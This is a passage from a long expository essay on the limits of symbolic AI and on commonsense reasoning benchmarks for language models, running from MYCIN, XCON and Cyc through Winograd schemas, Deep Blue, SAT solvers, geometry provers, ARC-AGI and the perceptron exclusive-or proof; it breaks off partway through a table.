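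Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how strongly seven models with public weights preferred "walk" to "drive" for a trip to the car wash, at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. The preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both trips, and the need for the car only lowered it by a roughly constant amount. A model that treated the car's presence as a strict precondition would prefer driving to the car wash at every distance, but six of the seven switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh recommended driving throughout, but it had little preference for walking even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away.

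A model can therefore answer correctly just because it tends to choose the cautious option. To detect this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions, where the two questions in each pair differ by one small edit. In one pair, the edit changes a couch to a lamp, so the object is no longer hard to carry. Human raters had to agree that each edit reversed the best choice. Ten models available in July 2026 then answered each version seven times. The table shows how often some of these models chose the option that the hidden constraint calls for, which is right only when the constraint applies.

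| | Constraint applies | Constraint removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |

Only DeepSeek V4 Pro distinguished the two versions as well as the raters did, and the raters' score is somewhat inflated because their own judgments determined which pairs to keep. All ten models applied an absent constraint more often than they missed a real one. They missed real constraints most often when an object had to be at the destination, as with the car wash. They were right on 73 percent of those questions, compared with at least 92 percent for every other kind of constraint. They chose driving only 46 percent of the time when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car.

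Telling models to state the preconditions first does not reliably help. Jo raised one model's score on the car-wash question from 0 to 85 percent with a prompt that made it reason in a fixed series of steps. But a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), reports that the same technique scored 100 percent in a ten-line prompt and between 0 and 30 percent in a sixty-line prompt of the kind used in real products. On the paired questions, Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations clearly helped, by about four percentage points. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions made it more likely to apply constraints that were absent.

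Models do worse when nothing in the question points to the problem. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,145 tasks that are impossible for an everyday reason, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and surrounds the flaw with numbers that make the task look like a calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, noticed the flaw and declined the task 54.8 percent of the time, and eight models did so less than 30 percent of the time. The researchers selected tasks that had already fooled a model, so these results don't show how often models fail in everyday use. Still, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which matched the human raters on the paired questions, succeeded only 14.4 percent of the time here, probably because the paired questions offer the right answer as one of two options, while these tasks require the model to notice the flaw itself.

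Most of these failures were not due to missing knowledge. When Wu and colleagues asked for the relevant fact on its own, the models could often supply it. Some mentioned the flaw during the task and carried on anyway. This resembles Fodor's distinction between being able to look up a fact and knowing that it matters.

Language models mostly avoid having to state what is relevant. Nobody writes frame axioms or lists of preconditions for them, and training gives them tendencies about what usually matters. This removes the labour that defeated the logicists, and it lets a model answer questions about couches, tyres and car washes that nobody prepared it for. But the distance experiment suggests that a model may weigh a necessary condition against other considerations when it should treat the condition as decisive. On short questions with two options, the best models have come close to McDermott's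 standard, which requires only that a machine err no more than people do. Fodor's question of how to specify relevance remains unanswered, since nobody can yet read such a specification out of the models' weights.

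## Entering knowledge by hand

A program does not have to work out what is relevant if its subject is so narrow that people can list nearly everything that matters. Expert systems, the most successful symbolic programs of the 1970s and 1980s, relied on this. An expert system consists of a knowledge base, which holds rules that come from specialists, and an inference engine, a general program that applies those rules.

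### MYCIN

Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues built MYCIN at Stanford University in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It had about 500 rules, including this one, put here in plain English:

- If the organism is gram-positive (a standard dye stains it purple), is round, and grows in chains, then there is evidence of strength 0.7 that it is a streptococcus.

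The 0.7 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true) that specialists estimated. It measures the strength of evidence and is not a probability. To identify an organism, MYCIN looked for rules that could name one, then checked their conditions by asking the doctor or applying other rules. Suppose the doctor is sure about the stain and the shape but gives the chains a certainty of only 0.8. MYCIN takes the lowest of the three certainties and multiplies it by 0.7, which gives 0.56. If a second rule supports the same conclusion with a strength of 0.4, it closes 40 percent of the remaining gap between 0.56 and 1:

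0.56 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.74.

In a trial published in 1979, eight outside specialists judged treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who had proposed each treatment. They accepted 65 percent of MYCIN's recommendations. Five specialists at Stanford scored between 42.5 and 62.5 percent, and a medical student scored 30 percent. The sample was small, and the Stanford specialists' low scores show how much experts disagreed, but the trial gave no sign that MYCIN was worse than those specialists at this task.

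Hospitals never adopted MYCIN for routine use. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, reports that experts gave him different reasons. Some thought the program would be fine if someone kept it up to date. For example, doctors came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished, and the program returned "unrecognized response" when a user typed in a bacterium it did not have. Others thought it was far from usable because it could not detect its own limitations.

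McCarthy's example of this was cholera. If a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of fluid loss long before that. MYCIN had entries for bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs, but none for illness or death. *Common Sense Knowledge*, another part of McCarthy's lecture, points out that MYCIN also did not predict what a treatment would do. The specialists had thought about the effects of each treatment, but the rules contained only their conclusions. A doctor could not ask MYCIN what might go wrong with penicillin or when the patient could go home.

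McCarthy called such programs "brittle". They were hard to extend beyond the cases their designers had in mind, and they usually gave no warning when a case fell outside that range. MYCIN did give an error message for an unknown bacterium, but its advice on cholera looked like any other advice. McCarthy accepted that a doctor would also know to treat the diarrhoea, so MYCIN could do reasonably well if its user had common sense.

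He doubted that more rules of the same kind could supply what was missing. People know that colliding objects often make a noise. They can use this fact to make a noise, avoid making one, explain one they have heard, or predict that a dog will bark when an intruder steps on gravel. A rule in a system like MYCIN ties a fact to one procedure, so each use would need its own rule.

### XCON

Digital Equipment Corporation built its VAX computers to order from thousands of possible parts. Orders sometimes lacked an essential part or combined incompatible parts. Employees called technical editors checked every order, which held up production. In 1978 Digital began working with John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not the Drew McDermott who worked on the Yale shooting problem) on an expert system to do the checking. He called it R1, and Digital renamed it XCON.

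XCON was a commercial success. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* says that by 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 percent accuracy and was thought to save Digital $25 million a year. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* says that for several years it was the only expert system in commercial use that other companies could judge the technology by.

XCON also kept growing, from about 750 rules in 1980 to 1,000 about a year later, 2,500 by around 1984 and 3,500 by 1986. A count from 1987 gives 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year, or about twelve every working day. XCON still configured orders well enough, but its rules were becoming harder to change, so Digital designed a new rule language and began to rewrite the system in it.

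Polit, who worked on AI at Digital, judged in *R1 And Beyond* that maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system. The engineers who took over XCON needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain it. Digital later trained maintainers with a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) also call maintenance expensive but well worth the money, since they had heard that XCON repaid its development cost every few months. Turning the first version into the 3,500-rule product had taken more than 50 person-years, or about one new rule per person per week, although that total includes testing and other work.

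Researchers called this slow step the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Much of what XCON needed was not written down anywhere. The technical editors could reliably describe the main stages of their work, but they were not used to stating the detailed constraints as general rules. Bobrow and colleagues therefore recommended watching experts solve real problems instead of only asking them to explain what they did. They wrote that at first every new case reveals something important that the rules leave out, and that rules that looked simple turn out to have exceptions. Experts also differ. The developers of a system for interpreting oil-well measurements discovered late in the project that their expert worked very differently from many of his colleagues.

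On this view, the best tasks for an expert system were routine ones that took a specialist an hour or two. Bobrow and colleagues warned against tasks that depend mostly on common sense, which they called "a tar pit that should be avoided".

### Cyc

Douglas Lenat had already started the kind of project they warned against. His earlier programs had used heuristics to make discoveries, but they soon stopped finding anything new, and he concluded that they needed a broad base of common sense. In 1984 he began Cyc at MCC, an American research consortium, where several dozen people entered everyday knowledge by hand. He moved the project to his own company, Cycorp, at the end of 1994.

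In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) gives examples of the facts his team entered. One is that you have to be awake to eat. Another is that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Lenat argues that even children's books are unlikely to state such facts, because writers assume readers already know them.

*Obituary for Cyc* (2025) recounts that he expected to enter knowledge by hand only until Cyc knew enough to learn by reading ordinary text and running its own scientific experiments. In 1986 he estimated that completing Cyc would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice as much.

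| | Rules or assertions | Person-years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lenat's estimate in 1986 | 250,000 to 500,000 | 1,000 to 2,000 |
| Cyc in 1995 | about 1 million | about 100 |
| Cyc after 40 years | about 30 million | about 2,000 |

The last row comes from Liu's critical essay *Cyc*, which puts the cost at $200 million, or just under $7 per assertion. Cyc received about as much labour as Lenat had asked for and ended up with at least 60 times as many entries, but the self-sustaining learning he had predicted never began. The entries may not be comparable, since an assertion can be much simpler than a rule, and the final total implies 15,000 entries per person-year, compared with about 55 for XCON. Still, it is hard to argue that Cyc fell short because Lenat lacked the resources he thought it needed.

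Cyc did have some practical uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a company called Lucid that used it to help doctors find patients with a particular medical history. Lucid also worked with financial firms on detecting insider trading. In one case, the system found from an old organisational chart that two people had once sat next to each other. It combined this with the general rule that people who sit together know each other, and flagged possible insider trading. The system could show each step of its reasoning, so a person could check it. However, people had to add new information to the knowledge base for the medical work.

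Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment", although he never managed to use it. Liu concludes that it failed and that there is still no evidence of its general intelligence, and partly blames Cycorp's secrecy. That secrecy gave outsiders few chances to measure what Cyc could do, so Liu's case rests more on missing evidence than on failed tests. Still, if Cyc had begun to learn on its own, Cycorp would have had good reason to demonstrate it, and it had decades to do so.

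### Rare cases and old rules

Lenat expected the need for hand-written knowledge to end eventually. One reason to doubt this is the long tail of rare situations. A few situations are common, but a very large number are each rare and together make up a substantial share of what a system encounters.

Suppose there are a million kinds of case, and a system needs one rule for each. The second most common kind occurs half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. The table shows what share of cases the system can handle if people write the rules for the most common kinds first.

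| Rules written | Share of cases covered |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 68% |
| 100,000 | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% |

Each further gain of 16 percentage points takes ten times as many new rules as the one before. At XCON's rate of about 55 rules per person-year, the final gain would take more than 16,000 person-years. The rare cases are also the hardest to collect, since an expert may see one only once in a career.

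XCON's history only partly fits this picture. Bobrow and colleagues classified the roughly 2,500 rules that Digital had added to the original system. Nearly half refined what XCON already did, about 35 percent dealt with new types of computer, and about 15 percent gave it new tasks, such as planning where cables should go. At least half of the growth therefore came from changes in what XCON had to do. A finished set of rules would have gone out of date as soon as Digital released another product. Bobrow and colleagues also describe an expert system at Xerox for diagnosing faults in a disk unit. The project stopped for three months, and by the time it resumed, Xerox had replaced the unit with one that was much easier to repair, so the rules were of little use.

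New rules can also interfere with old ones, as the rule about penguins did with the rule about birds. When a system grows about eightfold, from 750 rules to 6,200, the number of pairs of rules grows almost seventyfold, from about 281,000 to about 19 million. Most pairs of rules don't interact, but whoever changes a rule has to find the others it interacts with. At Digital, correcting an error sometimes meant redesigning a whole set of rules because of how they interacted with earlier ones.

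Interactions between rules can also be useful. Digital had another program, SID, that designed most of the logic circuits in its VAX 9000 computer from rules written by several experts. When rules contradicted each other, SID used overall targets for speed and chip area to settle the conflict. According to LIMSWiki's *Expert system*, the combined rules produced a better design than the experts could have produced themselves. But everyday reasoning usually lacks measurable goals like these for settling conflicts.

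Each improvement to a hand-built system tends to take more work than the last, and some of the work has to be redone whenever the world changes. The labor required limits how far such a system can practically be improved, but none of this proves that it must stop improving at some particular level.

### The trophy and the suitcase

If Lenat was right that written text leaves out common sense, then a program that learns only from text should do badly on questions that require common sense. Around 2010, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a way to test this. In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large", the word "it" means the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" means the suitcase. Levesque called such pairs of sentences Winograd schemas, after an example that Terry Winograd had published in 1972.

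The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a simple trick such as always picking the nearest noun will be right only half the time. Answering correctly seems to require knowing something about objects and containers.

Suitable sentences were hard to write. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the published collection, could produce about three pairs an hour. Many attempts failed because one version sounded unnatural or word associations gave away the answer. The standard collection has only 285 sentences.

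The Winograd Schema Challenge was held only once, in 2016, and offered $25,000 for a system that scored at least 90 percent and came close to human performance. The first round had 60 pronoun problems, mostly taken from existing texts. In a typical one, a donkey wished that a wart on its leg would disappear, and it did, and the system had to say what "it" was. *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz) reports a best score of 48 percent, or 58 percent after the organisers corrected a fault in the input files. No entrant qualified for the second round, which would have used real Winograd schemas. *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2016) reports that 21 people had given the intended answer 91 percent of the time.

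Most entrants used hand-entered knowledge and ran into the knowledge acquisition bottleneck again, on a very small scale. Kocijan and colleagues explain that these systems contained only the facts needed for the published examples, so they did no better than chance on new ones.

Learned systems closed the gap within three years. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first score above chance on the standard collection was 57.1 percent, in 2018. In May 2019 a system by Vid Kocijan and others reached 72.5 percent, and in November a language model called RoBERTa reached 90.1 percent. A language model can answer by replacing "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and comparing how probable the two sentences are. RoBERTa had also been trained on WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 similar sentences written by paid online workers, many of which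 did not meet Levesque's standards.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis in 2011 that the challenge would lead engineers to find clever tricks for this one kind of problem without making progress on understanding. Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the test's creators, concluded that he had been right. They considered the test easy for people and easy to mark, but not an adequate measure of common sense.

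Kocijan and colleagues had several reasons. Other researchers had found that word associations alone could solve 37 of 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and someone has to get "it" repaired. Word associations point to the roof, because people talk about repairing roofs much more often than trees. When Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed such clues and tightened the training and scoring, the models' scores dropped significantly. Kocijan and colleagues also argued that someone who knows how size affects fitting can use that knowledge to pack a suitcase or load a van, whereas a model trained to interpret pronouns may be able to use it only for pronouns.

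This last argument is strong against the systems of 2019 but weaker against later ones. Elazar and colleagues studied models trained specially for the task, and Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis does not cover models without such training. A current language model can answer the trophy question, explain the answer and suggest how to pack the suitcase, without separate training for each. Lenat was probably right that few books state that half a table is not a table, but many sentences make sense only if that is true, and a model can learn from them.

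By 2026 the original schemas were of little use for testing the best models. Scores had reached the human level years earlier, and the sentences had been on the web since the early 2010s, so models may have seen them in training. Paired questions are still used, however. In 2026 Li and colleagues wrote a set about couches and car washes, and only one of ten models matched the human raters on it.

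Kocijan and colleagues suggested replacing multiple-choice tests with larger tasks and free-form answers, even though these are harder to mark. The impossible tasks that Wu and colleagues published in 2026 are closer to that kind of test, and even the best model often failed them.

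## Whether the limits of symbolic systems were fixed

XCON and Cyc took more and more labour to improve, but symbolic AI did not end with them. Researchers have given three main explanations of why symbolic AI stalled. The explanations lead to different expectations about what symbolic programs could still achieve, and several later programs tested those expectations.

### Dreyfus and Papert

The earliest explanation came from Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who argued in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that people handle information in ways that no digital computer can. He considered someone betting on a horse race. The horse's age, jockey and past results usually settle the choice, but the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might just have had a fight with the owner. People keep such possibilities at the edge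 of their attention without going through them. A program must either check an endless list of them one by one, or leave some out and occasionally miss the one that matters.

Dreyfus also thought computers could not tolerate ambiguity or separate the essential features of a situation from the accidental ones. He sorted intelligent activities by how much they depend on these abilities.

| Type of activity | Examples | Dreyfus's forecast for digital computers |
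| --- | --- | --- |
| Association | Word-by-word translation | Programmable |
| Simple formal problems | Noughts and crosses, draughts | Programmable |
| Complex formal problems | Chess, Go | Programmable only to a small extent |
| Everyday activity without strict rules | Riddles, translation that depends on context | Not programmable |

Early successes had been followed by years of little progress, and he took this as a sign that the boundary "is near".

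In *Hubert Dreyfus*, Brey (2001) illustrates Dreyfus's regress of rules with the word "hot". A rule that chooses the meaning "spicy" when the text is about Mexican food fails if the text is describing a dish that is too hot to touch, so the program needs a second rule for when to apply the first. In 1986 Dreyfus and his brother Stuart added that rules are mainly for beginners. A chess novice follows advice such as moving the knights before the bishops, while a grandmaster recognises what to do from thousands of earlier positions. The brothers concluded that expert systems could become competent but never expert.

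Seymour Papert, who worked on AI at MIT, wrote an angry reply to Dreyfus's early articles, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He objected that Dreyfus took the failure of one method as proof that no method could work. For example, Dreyfus had assumed that a computer must read a long list item by item to find an entry, but this is unnecessary if the list is in alphabetical order, like a telephone directory. Dreyfus had also argued that the meaning of each word depends on the context and the context depends on the words, so a program that needs precise meanings would go round in a circle. Papert answered with the equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Each unknown depends on the other, but the equations can still be solved, giving x = 100 and y = 1.

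Papert also complained that Dreyfus ignored quantities. A program that fails on a small computer might succeed on one with a million times the capacity, but Dreyfus's theory had "no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'". Like Drew McDermott later, Papert pointed out that people overlook things too. Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Papert arranged for him to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt, and Dreyfus lost. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing existing programs, not making a prediction.

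Papert distinguished four kinds of barrier. "Turing barriers" are things no finite machine can do. The others are a lack of ideas, of money and computing power, and of talented people. He thought that intelligence depends on a large body of knowledge, and that the small experiments of the time had therefore mostly failed for lack of money and people.

Papert was right that Dreyfus had not shown anything to be impossible, but his own diagnosis has not held up well. Cyc later received plenty of money and labour without clearly acquiring general common sense. Papert also dismissed as romantics the researchers who expected intelligence to emerge from randomly connected, self-organising machines, which is a fair description of neural networks.

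Dreyfus was largely right that people would not manage to write down rules for everyday activity. But his claim was about digital computers, and neural networks, which run on them, now answer riddles and translate in context. According to Brey, Dreyfus found networks more promising than rules but thought a network would need the complexity of a human brain, and a humanlike body, to acquire common sense. Language models have learned much of it from text, without a body.

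### Cheaper computing or missing information

Richard Sutton, a reinforcement learning researcher, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that make use of computing win in the end because computing keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power will stay the same. They build their own knowledge into a program, which helps for a few years, until a simpler method that uses far more computing overtakes the program.

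Millidge's version starts from the total work needed to reach a given level of performance, which people or machines can do. Because of the long tail of rare cases, each further improvement takes more work than the last, whoever does it. If the price of computing halves every two years, a dollar buys about a million times as much computing after forty years, but people writing rules get no such gain.

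Sun (2026), in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, instead emphasises what symbols leave out. A traffic light reduces the positions, speeds and intentions at a junction to red, yellow or green. The light can be green when the junction is clear, and also when a lorry is about to run the red light on the other road. A program that receives only the word "green" must do the same thing in both cases, however well it reasons.

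This proven limit is very simple. The same procedure gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. The limit fits MYCIN's advice on cholera, since MYCIN had no symbol for death. But it holds only while the symbols stay the same, and someone can always add a symbol such as "lorry approaching". It also applies to learned systems, which is why the neuron in the Tweety example could not tell ostriches from robins.

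Sun concludes more broadly that explicit reasoning exists to make up for information that a model omits, so richer models need less of it. This conflates omitted consequences, which reasoning can work out, with distinctions that the symbols have lost, which reasoning cannot recover. In chess, for example, a complete description of the position includes everything that affects the best move, but finding that move can still take an enormous amount of reasoning.

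The explanations therefore differ most on chess, logic and geometry, where symbols can capture the whole problem. Dreyfus expected little progress on the harder problems of this kind. If Sutton and Millidge are right, symbolic programs will keep improving where they can use more computing but fall behind where they need more hand-written knowledge. Sun's explanation gives no reason to expect failure unless the symbols leave out something relevant.

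### Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. Deep Blue used alpha-beta pruning and no neural network. Its special chips examined about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. With ideal pruning, that is enough to look about 13 moves ahead. Deep Blue usually looked about 12 moves ahead, and much further along lines of forced replies. Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be champion within ten years. It took thirty years longer than that, but Dreyfus was also wrong to think that chess programs were near their limit.

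Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* presents the match as a victory for massive, deep search over methods based on human understanding of chess. Nielsen, a physicist, objects that Deep Blue was also a triumph of expert knowledge. Its formula for scoring positions used about 8,000 features, and grandmasters helped IBM's team improve the formula.

Later chess programs make the two ingredients easier to separate. Stockfish, the leading free program, began using a small neural network to score positions in 2020. By early 2024, its developers had removed the last of the hand-written formula, which depended on human knowledge of chess, but kept the alpha-beta search, which uses computing. This fits Sutton's explanation well.

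Brey doubts that Deep Blue's success can carry over to fields such as medicine and economics, because the relevant facts do not form a closed set. Brey is probably right about medicine as a whole, but MYCIN did at least as well as the Stanford specialists in its trial. This counts against the Dreyfus brothers' view that rules can never reach an expert's level, even on a narrow task.

### Solvers that record their mistakes

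A SAT solver takes a logical formula and looks for a way to make it true, or proves that there is none. The problem is NP-hard, and a formula with n yes-or-no variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments. In the early 1990s, a few hundred variables were often too many, but modern solvers handle many industrial formulas with millions of variables, for tasks such as checking chip designs.

Most of these solvers use clause learning, which researchers developed in the late 1990s. Suppose a solver is deciding who will come to a party, under these rules:

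- If Ann and Dave both come, Bob comes.
- If Dave comes, Carol comes.
- Bob and Carol do not both come.

The solver guesses that Ann comes, makes forty guesses about other people, and then guesses that Dave comes. Bob must then come under the first rule and Carol under the second, which breaks the third. The solver traces the conflict back and finds that only the guesses about Ann and Dave caused it. It adds a new rule, "Ann and Dave do not both come", goes straight back to its guess about Ann, and concludes that Dave stays at home. A solver that only undid its latest guess could repeat the mistake under each of the more than a trillion combinations of the other forty guesses.

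The solver derives the new rule from the old ones in two steps of resolution, without anything resembling training on examples. But the rule lets it skip a huge part of the search, and industrial formulas are often structured enough that conflicts depend on few variables.

The best-known result concerns Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 with 3² + 4² = 5². The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100 for settling whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. There are more than 10²³⁵⁵ ways to colour 7,825 numbers. Their program split the problem into about a million parts and finished in two days on 800 processor cores. It produced a 200-terabyte proof, which a separate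 program checked.

Cheaper computing explains only part of this progress. In 2020, Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider compared twenty-year-old solvers on new computers with new solvers on twenty-year-old computers, and found that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware. This is to be expected, because an exponential search gains little from faster hardware alone.

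Haken's theorem still applies to clause learning, because clause learning works by resolution. A solver that uses only clause learning therefore needs exponentially many steps for the pigeonhole problem. Some solvers avoid this by adding a counting method. Random formulas with several hundred variables can also be too hard for solvers that handle industrial formulas with millions of variables.

### Olympiad geometry

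In the late 1970s the Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-tsun published a way to prove geometry theorems with algebra. One example is the theorem that any point on a circle forms a right angle with the two ends of a diameter. If the ends are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and the point is (x, y), the assumption that the point lies on the circle is x² + y² − 1 = 0, and the claim that the angle is a right angle is (x + 1)(x − 1) + y² = 0. Multiplying out the second equation gives the first, so the claim follows from the assumption. In harder problems, a program divides the claim's polynomial by those of the assumptions, eliminating one unknown at a time. If the remainder is zero, the theorem holds, except perhaps in special cases such as two points coinciding.

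DeepMind tested AlphaGeometry in 2024 on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Shiven Sinha and colleagues then ran Wu's method on the same problems on an ordinary laptop, with at most five minutes per problem. In late 2025 Boyan Duan and colleagues published HAGeo, a program which has no neural network and uses hand-written heuristics to decide which points to add to a diagram.

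| Method | Neural network? | Problems solved out of 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGeometry's deduction rules alone | No | 14 |
| Wu's method alone | No | 15 |
| Wu's method with deduction rules | No | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | Yes | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry with Wu's method | Yes | 27 |
| HAGeo | No | 28 |

The average gold medallist would solve about 26 of these problems and the average silver medallist about 23. Adding the right extra point can look like a flash of insight, and AlphaGeometry relies on its network for this step. HAGeo's score shows that the step doesn't require a network, though HAGeo's design could build on what had already worked in AlphaGeometry.

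This counts against the view that hand-built systems always lose as computing gets cheaper. But in geometry, a small set of rules covers a very large number of problems, so there are few of the rare cases that made Cyc so expensive. The test also leaves out some of the difficulty, because people first translated each problem into a formal language, and the set contains only problems that this language can express.

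### AlexNot

The ARC-AGI tests are a harder case for symbolic programs because every task has its own hidden rule. Each task in ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one grid before a change and one after. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules all draw on basic ideas such as movement, counting, and same or different, but nobody can write them in advance. Most people can solve most of the tasks.

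In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot, a 2026 program that attempts these tasks without a neural network. For each task, it searches for a short program that turns the "before" grids into the "after" grids. It scores candidates on how many errors they make and how complicated they are. Suppose the hidden rule moves every coloured square one place to the right. A program that stores the right answers makes no errors but is very long, and one that does nothing is short but wrong. "Move everything one place right" is short and correct, so it gets the best score.

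AlexNot looks for such programs by evolutionary search, repeatedly varying its candidates and favouring the better ones. Trying changes blindly would take far too long, so hand-written pattern-matchers detect familiar relationships in the grids to guide the search. AlexNot produces several weighted answers, and people can read the programs behind them.

AlexNot scored 13.33 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, using about 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per task. Case and Danger call this on a par with the top three scores in the 2025 contest, which ARC Prize, the organiser, lists as 24.0, 16.5 and 12.6 percent. The comparison is generous, since AlexNot beat only the third of these and the contest used private tasks that entrants could not see. The difference in cost is more impressive, because the contest entries cost about $0.20 per task.

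AlexNot and NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, together scored 31.53 percent on the contest leaderboard. That is 7.5 points above NVARC's official score, but the two scores may come from different hidden tasks, so AlexNot may have added more or less than that.

Case and Danger claim that symbolic reasoning alone can solve some unfamiliar problems, and that combining symbolic and neural methods works better than using either alone. They don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI, and they call AlexNot a proof of concept. Its scores support these modest claims.

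Letting a learned system write the programs gave far better results. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a language model that writes and tests a program for each task, with several agents working separately. It scored 87.22 percent on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Like AlexNot, it searches for an explicit program, but its candidates come from a trained model rather than hand-written pattern-matchers. AlphaGo made much the same change to the search for moves in Go.

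These results also bear on Sun's prediction that richer models will need less explicit symbolic reasoning. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's finding that OpenAI's model solved interactive puzzles by writing a compact symbolic description of each one, including positions, lengths and the effect of every control. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued for combining neural networks with symbols, sees this as vindicating that view, though he notes that nobody knows how robust the ability is. The finding suggests that a better model may use more symbolic reasoning on unfamiliar problems, because it can invent suitable symbols as it goes. This does not refute Sun, who allows that AI systems will keep using symbols wherever they help.

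### What was fixed

Only a few of the limits that symbolic systems met are proven. Haken's theorem still applies to every program that relies on resolution alone. Bylander's result still prevents any planner from being fast on all STRIPS problems, if P and PSPACE differ. No program can recover a distinction that its input has lost. The first limit can be avoided by using another method of proof, the second by accepting failure on some problems, and the third by providing a richer input.

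Symbolic programs struggled with chess, large logical formulas and olympiad geometry mainly because these problems required too much computation. Cheaper computing and better algorithms overcame these limits, and symbolic programs benefited from both. The worst cases are as hard as they were, but they mattered less in practice than Lighthill and Dreyfus expected.

The failures on everyday exceptions, relevance and common sense came mostly from writing the knowledge by hand. *Don't Forget Imagination!* (Vityaev and Mantsivoda, 2025), which favours a new kind of symbolic model, calls the lack of learning the decisive fault of the old ones. Nobody has proved that rules for common sense cannot exist. In a sense some now do, since a trained network is a finite list of arithmetic instructions that a digital computer carries out. Papert imagined a sealed computer that sorts blocks into two piles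 by a criterion that observers cannot work out. They might conclude that no program could do this, although a program is doing it. Dreyfus similarly mistook people's difficulty in stating the rules for a limit of the machine.

Even this limit may be loosening, because hand-built systems take less work to extend when a language model does much of the writing. Case and Danger, for example, used Anthropic's Claude models for help with AlexNot's code.

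The argument from past success therefore wrongly assumes that learned systems have overcome fixed limits. The limits they overcame came mostly from the amount of computing and labour required, which was never fixed. They have not overcome the proven limits.

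## The argument that learned systems have no known ceiling

Learned systems have also had proven limits. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, the MIT researcher who had attacked Dreyfus, published "Perceptrons", a mathematical study of networks like Rosenblatt's. The best-known task the simplest of these networks cannot do is computing exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

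### A lamp with two switches

Suppose a hallway lamp has a switch at each end and is on when exactly one switch is up. Let x and y stand for the switches, with 1 for up and 0 for down. A single-layer perceptron adds weighted inputs like the neuron in the Tweety example, here with weights u and v, but it outputs 1 ("on") if the sum is greater than a threshold t and 0 otherwise. To match the lamp, it has to meet four conditions:

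- Both switches down, lamp off: 0 ≤ t
- Only the first up, lamp on: u > t
- Only the second up, lamp on: v > t
- Both up, lamp off: u + v ≤ t

Adding the second and third conditions gives u + v > 2t. By the first condition, t is not negative, so 2t ≥ t and therefore u + v > t, which contradicts the fourth condition. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so training cannot find any.

A hidden layer of two extra neurons between the inputs and the output removes the limit. The first neuron outputs 1 if x + y is greater than 0.5, which means at least one switch is up. The second outputs 1 if x + y is greater than 1.5, which means both are up. The output neuron subtracts the second neuron's output from the first's and turns the lamp on if the result is greater than 0.5.

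| Switches | At least one up? | Both up? | Difference | Lamp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | off |
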